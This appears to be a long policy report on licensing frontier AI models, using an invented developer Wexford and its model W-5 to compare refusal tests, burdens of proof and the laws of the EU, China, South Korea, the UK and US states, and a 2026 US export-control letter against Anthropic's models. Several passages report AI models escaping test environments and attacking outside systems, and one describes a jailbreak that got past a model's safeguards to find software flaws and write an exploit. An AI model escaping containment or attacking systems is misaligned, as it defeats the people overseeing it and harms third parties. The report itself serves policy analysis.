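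Wexford may also want to use W-5 to help build its successor while waiting for permission to release W-5. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as a kind of deployment, with its own requirements. In December 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

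### Four grounds for refusal

A safety case is supposed to show that a system is acceptably safe, but "acceptably safe" does not specify how much danger the board should accept. Suppose the board estimates that, with all its safeguards, W-5 has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, an average of 20 deaths a year. The board also estimates that W-5 will prevent 200 deaths a year by helping doctors and securing hospital computers. Wexford has completed every required test and audit. W-5 can also design and train a more capable model without human help.

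| Test | What the board asks | Decision on W-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk limit | Is the yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000? | Refuse, because the chance is twice the limit |
| Benefits against risks | Do the expected benefits exceed the expected harm? | Approve, because W-5 prevents ten times as many deaths as it causes |
| Compliance with a process | Did the company take all the required steps? | Approve |
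| Capability limit | Does the model have a forbidden ability? | Refuse, however good the safeguards are |

Small changes to the facts would alter some of these decisions. If Wexford offered W-5 only to hospitals and this cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 20,000, the model would satisfy the absolute limit but still fail the capability limit. If Wexford had skipped an audit, its application would fail the process test even though the model was the same.

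Supporters of regulation disagree about which of these tests to use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would let the government block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". This is an absolute limit, but it has no numerical threshold. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to hold each developer's published safety framework to federal minimum standards, which is mainly a test of process. ControlAI favors capability limits and would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Anthropic wrote in the same June proposal that AI systems were already automating AI research, so the first ban could cover work that leading developers already do.

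The FDA weighs benefits against risks when it reviews drugs, but this approach is harder to justify for AI. Patients can decline a risky drug, and those who take it hope to benefit. A disaster caused by W-5 could kill people who may never have used the model and whom nobody had asked to accept the risk.

The absolute limit and the comparison of benefits and risks also depend on probabilities that regulators don't yet have. An agency could begin using the other two tests, compliance with a process and capability limits, much sooner. It can check whether a company carried out an audit, but a company may take every required step and still produce a dangerous model. Capability limits would catch some of those models but would also block useful ones. A new agency should probably require compliance with a process as the minimum for every license, and reserve capability limits for a few abilities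 that no known safeguard can contain.

### Who has to prove what, and by when

The board's estimate for W-5 was unrealistically precise. Suppose instead that experts put the yearly chance of disaster anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and that the legal limit is 1 in 10,000. Wexford loses if it has to prove that W-5 is below the limit, but wins on the same evidence if the agency has to prove that W-5 is above it. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than the limit while the science is weak.

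The Future of Life Institute and most supporters of licensing put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its model and chose to build it. If the government instead had a power to block dangerous releases, as Anthropic proposes, a release could remain legal until officials acted, and they would then probably have to produce evidence of the danger.

A deadline can implicitly shift the burden, depending on whether the law treats an agency's silence as approval or refusal. If silence means approval, an overworked agency will license models that nobody has examined, and applicants will have a reason to submit more paperwork than it can review. If silence means refusal, officials can block a project by doing nothing and never give reasons that a court could review. American drug law moved from the first rule to the second in 1962, when Congress also raised the FDA's time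 limit from 60 days to 180.

The model bill gives a panel of three randomly chosen judges 60 days to decide on each application, but Mowshowitz says its drafters expected that the agency might sometimes lack the capacity to meet that deadline. If Wexford had 50,000 chips sitting idle, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the delay would cost it $2.4 million a day, or $144 million over 60 days. Its real loss would be smaller because it could use the chips for other work in the meantime. ControlAI's proposal would automatically approve only applications that closely resemble an existing license and involve no significant gain in ability. This would reduce the agency's routine work, but developers of novel models would still have to wait for a decision.

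*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish how long it takes to build a system and to check it. Training W-5 takes 69 days. If checking it takes 120 days, Wexford could finish training another model before the agency has decided on this one. The paper also proposes that every decision have a named owner and a written record of who objected beforehand. A licensing agency could apply the same rule to itself, which would make it harder for officials to let a deadline pass and blame the backlog.

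### After the decision

Suppose W-5 is already on sale when Wexford discovers a trick that gets past W-5's safeguards, and the company wants to retrain the model slightly to fix this. Under *Certified Safe*, it would notify the agency and keep the model running while testers repeat some of the experiments. The model bill is stricter and would require a new permit for any substantial change to the model or its group of users, or for adding features missing from the original training permit. Mowshowitz complains that the bill doesn't make clear what counts as a feature.

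Customers can also make a model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, so *Certified Safe* would have the agency and the company periodically retest W-5 using the best tools then available.

If inspectors later find that Wexford has switched off its monitoring for a large customer, the agency can fine the company and suspend or revoke its license. A suspension lets officials act on early evidence and reverse the decision if they are wrong. The model bill would also give the government emergency powers to suspend permits and seize weights. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, stressed in a *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that these powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

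Revoking Wexford's license to deploy W-5 would still leave the company with a copy. The model bill addresses this with a separate permit for weights. ControlAI would let regulators delete the systems of a developer that broke the prohibitions it proposes. Deleted weights couldn't be returned if the company won an appeal, so locking them away until the courts have finished would be safer.

Under the model bill, a company that the judges turn down can ask an appeal board to reconsider the whole case, and then go to court. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards. Criminal courts allow repeated appeals because their worst mistake is to punish an innocent person, but the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model, and each appeal gives the applicant another chance at approval. Jules Robins, a reader he quotes, noticed that the bill partly remedies this by giving a second official the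 legal standing to object when the agency head is not cautious enough.

Wexford would see the matter differently. If the agency wrongly refused to let it train W-5 and a court reversed the decision a year later, competitors might already have built models better than W-5.

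## Which laws in force let a government refuse or stop a frontier model?

No AI law in force in the European Union, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to get permission before training a model. If it could get the chips, the invented company Wexford could start its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training run for W-5 in any of these places, and would at most have to notify officials. The laws differ much more in what officials can do later. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot from the public until they accept its filing, and the EU can demand that a developer take a model off its market. The American states can fine a company that hides its safety practices or departs from them, but their frontier AI laws don't let officials block a release.

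### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. W-5 would pass that level in the first week of its 69-day run. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

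Wexford would know this before the run began, but it would not have to wait for a reply. It could argue in its notification that W-5 poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagreed, Wexford would have to meet the stricter duties but could continue training.

Those duties include testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, protecting the weights from theft and reporting serious incidents. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that spells out the duties. Signatories promise to continue developing a model, or to release it, only if its risks are acceptable, and they send officials a report on each new model. The report has much in common with a safety case, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model.

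The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers as a sequence. Article 91 lets officials demand documents and information. Article 92 lets them evaluate a model themselves or appoint experts to do it, with access to the source code. If they find a problem, *Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Officials may negotiate first, and the Commission can make a developer's promises binding instead of taking further action.

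Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. AI Now observes that large technology companies can budget for fines, and a company could in theory pay and keep selling, but few would choose to do so at that price.

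The conditions for the harshest measures are vague. The Commission can demand that a developer mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would still expect a recall to be proportionate to the danger, and the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides.

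Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Between those dates, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. This postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. The Omnibus did not change Article 93, and the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule.

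So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers, and it had not restricted,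 withdrawn or recalled a model.

Recalling a model would take a lot of work, and the EU's AI Office is small. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's cybersecurity agency has helped by testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

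### Models that have not reached the EU market

The investigations concern models that misbehaved during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a model for internal use only played the broadest part in the Hugging Face breach.

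It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such a model. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escaped a closed test environment and attacked real computers, when the developer did not intend a real-world test.

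The European Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. Andrš argues that models may be subject to the law even if their developers only use them internally. The Act's preamble gives some support to both readings, since it excuses some purely internal uses of a company's own model but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

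The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for a model that its developer later sells in the EU. Without that reading, a company could ignore security during training and start complying only at release, when the weights might already have been stolen. The argument is weaker for a model that never goes on sale, because the AI Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model or system on the market or into service.

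Even if the courts accept the broad reading, Article 93 is poorly suited to unreleased models. The Commission can't withdraw a model that nobody has put on the market, so it would have to rely on its power to demand mitigation measures after an evaluation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that such measures could include cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. An order to pause training would go further, and because Article 93 neither mentions nor excludes one, a developer would almost certainly challenge it in court.

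In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the AI Act requires. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not enforce it until August.

A developer can also keep a model out of the EU. The Commission can bar a model from a market of about 450 million people, which few companies would want to lose, but it can't stop an American company from selling the same model in the United States.

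### China

China mainly controls the public release of chatbots and other generative AI services. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any such service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers most general chatbots. China has no general license for training and no compute threshold.

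On paper, the filing looks like a notification. The 2023 rules refer to an earlier regulation on algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after it launches a service. That regulation tells officials to refuse a filing within 30 working days, with reasons, if the documents are incomplete, but it doesn't say they may refuse one because they object to the product itself.

In practice, the regulator treats the filing for a generative AI service as a license. The company applies to the provincial office, which checks the documents and tests the model before passing the case to the national regulator. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot was open only to invited users for more than five months, until officials cleared it and several rivals in August 2023. A company that fails usually revises its model and tries again. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one developer in Hangzhou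 had failed its first review without being told clearly why, asked other companies what to change, and passed months later.

A technical standard from February 2024 told companies to test a model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and required acceptable answers to 90 percent of those asked. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should. The standard listed 31 risks, beginning with threats to the political system and including discrimination, violations of privacy and unfair competition. A model could pass and still be able to help a criminal break into a bank, because the standard hardly tested for such abilities.

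The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and for 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of successful applicants only, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it refuses. It has handled far more cases than a frontier licensing agency would face, though most of these services were much less capable than a frontier model.

The rules do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Wexford could therefore train W-5 there and use it internally without a filing. Once a service is public, officials can order the company to correct violations, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

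On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could apply to training, but the announcement did not require developers to get permission to train a model.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires developers of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. The government set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and added further conditions, including that the system use the most advanced technology. According to the ministry, no existing model met all these criteria when the law took effect.

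The minister can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The minister could give such an order to a company that skipped its risk assessment, but a company that completed the assessment and found serious dangers would not automatically have to keep its model off the market. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Wexford's chips cost about $2.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would equal the cost of running them for about 12 minutes.

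The United Kingdom has some of the best government testers of frontier models, but the government has no power to act on what they find. Its AI Security Institute examines models, sometimes before release, by agreement with the developers, who can refuse access or release a model despite the testers' concerns. In July 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not enacted them.

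Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor needs approval from British ministers before taking a large stake in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The government can therefore block the sale of an AI developer, but it has no similar power to stop the developer from training a model.

One advantage of the voluntary arrangement is that companies can show the institute unfinished work without fearing that its staff will use the results to refuse a license. But the arrangement is least reliable when a test goes badly, because that is when a company has the most to lose by acting on the result.

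### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027. Their definitions, duties and enforcement methods are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

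SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take above the threshold. It imposes the most duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If Wexford were that large, it would have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Wexford would have to publish a report on W-5 when it released the model. It would also have to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, which few other laws mention.

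Wexford would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people were in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours for its reports. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, so it can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If Wexford had promised not to release a model that could break into company networks without human help, releasing one would break the law. But Wexford can weaken its own promise, because the law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

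The original bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Wexford could have released W-5 without a license or other approval, but the state would have had legal grounds to stop the release. The governor and the legislature dropped the prohibition when they rewrote the law to resemble California's. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) stresses how far the two laws have converged.

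The rewritten law adds a form of registration. Large developers must file a statement about their company and its owners with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The office can take action against developers that don't file, but it has no general power to reject an honest statement because the company's model is dangerous.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and large developers must undergo one every year. The auditors check whether a company follows its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer with modest standards could pass easily. The audits should still be useful, because outsiders otherwise have little way to tell whether a company does what its framework describes. The law firm Akerman compares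 the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose their risks and lets investors decide what to do about them. The comparison is imperfect because investors can avoid a risky stock, while the victims of a cyberattack don't choose which model the attacker uses.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is fair for the state laws, which let developers decide how much safety is enough. It is too broad if it includes the EU, where the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks and officials can judge whether they have.

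### Older laws that have stopped chatbots

Governments have interrupted AI services several times, mostly under laws written for other purposes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its chatbot, which resumed in April. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

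Data protection law can also affect training. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator asked it to wait. Two months later the same regulator went to court over X's use of posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend its use of Europeans' data. These cases are probably the closest that European officials have come to stopping a training run. But they restricted only some of the training data, and Meta released its largest Llama model up to that point in July 2024, while its plan was on hold.

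These cases show that a regulator can act within days when it has a clear legal ground and the company wants to stay in the market. But that ground has to cover the danger in question. A privacy regulator can't easily ban a model for being good at breaking into computers, and a company that obtained its training data lawfully could satisfy the regulator without making the model any safer.

### How the regimes compare

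The table covers powers that apply to AI models or to the data used to train them. "No approval" means the developer may have duties at that stage but doesn't need an official's consent.

| Regime | What it covers | Before training | Before release | After release | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold; no approval | Risk assessment and mitigation; no approval | Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
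| EU data protection law | Personal data, including data used for training | No general approval, but regulators can forbid particular uses of data | Same | Regulators can order a company to stop processing data | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations |
| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | No approval | Security assessment and filing, which officials can refuse in practice | Officials can suspend the service | Suspension, and penalties under other laws |
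| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 FLOP that meet further conditions | No approval | Risk assessment; no approval | Minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | No approval | Voluntary testing | No recall power specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | No approval | Published framework and model report; no approval | Incident reports; no recall power | $1 million per violation |
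| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Models above 10^26 operations | Company registration for large developers; no approval of the run | Published framework and model report; no approval | Incident reports; no recall power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Models above 10^26 operations | No approval | Published framework and model report; no approval | Incident reports and yearly audits; no recall power | Civil penalties |

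## Can the US executive withhold a model under powers it already has?

The US executive can withhold a model in practice, but whether it acted lawfully when it did so is unsettled. No federal statute requires a license for frontier models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of them out of use for more than two weeks by sending their developer, Anthropic, a letter based on export control law. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and no court ruled on the letter.

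### The order and the letter

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

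This disclaimer only stops officials from citing that section as their authority for a license. Section 5(a) preserves any powers agencies hold under other laws, so the order did not make the Commerce letter illegal. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a fair criticism of the policy when it called the letter the same preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that look for and repair weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

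Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic needed a license to send either model abroad or to release it to a foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. The license requirement covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal charges for violations, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

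Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. A developer that could check its users' nationality might respond to the same letter by cutting off only foreigners.

Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 without a license, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed blocked until June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile improved its safeguards and promised officials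 earlier access to new models, computing power for government tests, and staff to work with the testers.

HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, beginning with approved organizations. OpenAI began the staggered release on June 26. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), OpenAI described its first users as a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" and called the arrangement a short-term step. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's.

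In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, testified before a House committee. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily, he replied that developers had now learned that BIS could restrict who gets their models (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that declines the review still breaks no law unless Commerce sends it a letter. But the threat of restriction gives officials much of the influence that a licensing agency would have, without an application, a deadline or written reasons.

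### What the jailbreak could do

The government gave its account mostly through interviews and social media. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks said the jailbroken model was Fable, the public version. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

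Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much less alarming account, in which officials had provided only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned.

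By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

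On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak. It had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, so others could check the result. The government published no technical findings. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and referred questions about testing to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

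Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor reported that they worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a similar single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access. Hoefer adds that Anthropic says officials never raised this with it.

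Hoefer also identifies the policy choice behind the dispute, which is whether officials should control a model only when it adds to what an adversary can already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's tests are a nearly complete defense under the first rule but irrelevant under the second, which would cover almost every frontier model. Officials can defend the second, stricter rule by arguing that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That argument would be strong for published weights, but it is weaker for Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off in an evening. Commerce never said which rule it was applying, and it did not restrict GPT-5.5.

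### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to notify one company that it now needs a license for a given item or transaction. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments. In August 2022 it used such a letter to require Nvidia to get a license before selling certain AI chips to China and Russia. These letters usually concern particular buyers or destinations, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. Kessler testified that the letter had received no interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary license applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

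Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that is good at finding security flaws could help those services. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a finding of risk, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to control access by every foreign person. The risk from Chinese intelligence does not seem to justify requiring a license for a programmer in Toronto to use the model, unless officials think Anthropic could not separate such users from the intelligence services.

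The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), has no list of countries. It comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The difficulty is procedural, because the act also sets out a process for identifying those technologies that involves several agencies and public notice. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's testimony suggests that Lutnick had not.

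Both provisions also require an export, and this is the weakest part of the government's case. Fable 5's users sent questions over the internet and received answers, but the model's weights stayed on the computers that ran it. The government can rely on the deemed export rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil counts as having exported it to the country the foreigner comes from. That argument depends on whether answering a prompt "releases" the model.

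*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that access to the model counts as an export. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release if it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers execute, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. All three were still on the agency's website when Commerce sent the letter, according to Mayer Brown.

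Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, called the legal authority "plausible". He was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he separated three things that the government might be trying to control:

| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Effect on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Reaches foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary users |
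| Dangerous answers | Arguable, because "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items | Reaches an answer that helps a foreign user build a cyberweapon |
| All use of the model | Doubtful, because export law has not traditionally covered online software | Reaches every foreign user |

Rozenshtein thought the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard post replies that Lutnick's letter was not about the models' answers. He named the two models and did not say which controlled items their output might help someone make. Rozenshtein also has his strongest doubts about the broad ban that Commerce imposed, so the two assessments are closer than their wording, "plausible" and "a considerable stretch", suggests.

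The government has a better argument based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, giving access is not so different from handing over the technology. But distillation takes many queries, often through coordinated accounts. It is therefore a poor reason to stop a Canadian from asking one question, though it could be a reason to license bulk access or access from China.

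Anthropic could also have cited an exemption for published software, which the Harvard post calls a "plausible out". But if answering prompts doesn't release a model to anyone, it presumably doesn't publish the model either. The exemption is more useful as a reply if the government argues that answering prompts does release the model. The government would then have to explain how Anthropic had released Fable 5 to millions of people without making it public.

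In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would settle the matter. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet, and it was still pending at the end of June. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power today. But courts treat unenacted bills as weak evidence, because sponsors may only want to remove doubt about a power the agency already has.

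In November BIS restricted some remote use without that bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The license requirement applies to the shipment of a physical chip, so BIS did not have to treat each login as an export. A similar rule for models would need a comparable shipment to license, and the weights of a hosted model don't cross a border.

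### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, although it was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. A judge found that decision and related measures illegal in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the government over the letter in Washington on June 23. The company makes software for lawyers that runs on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*.

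Legion asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether access is an export.

The next plaintiff would have a harder time than the weakness of the government's theory suggests. People who think a federal agency has misread a statute normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law. A plaintiff can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted wholly outside its powers. But the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim succeeds only if an agency exceeds its powers and violates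 a specific prohibition in a statute. A court might therefore think that BIS had misread the word "release" and still be unable to overturn its decision on that ground.

These letters are also hard to challenge in court because they can end before a lawsuit does. This one lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits reach a final judgment that fast. A developer under such an order has to choose between litigating for months and negotiating for weeks. HSF Kramer advises companies to consider negotiation, and Anthropic's experience supports that advice. But if every developer settles, officials can keep using a legally doubtful power for years.

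### Laws for war and emergencies

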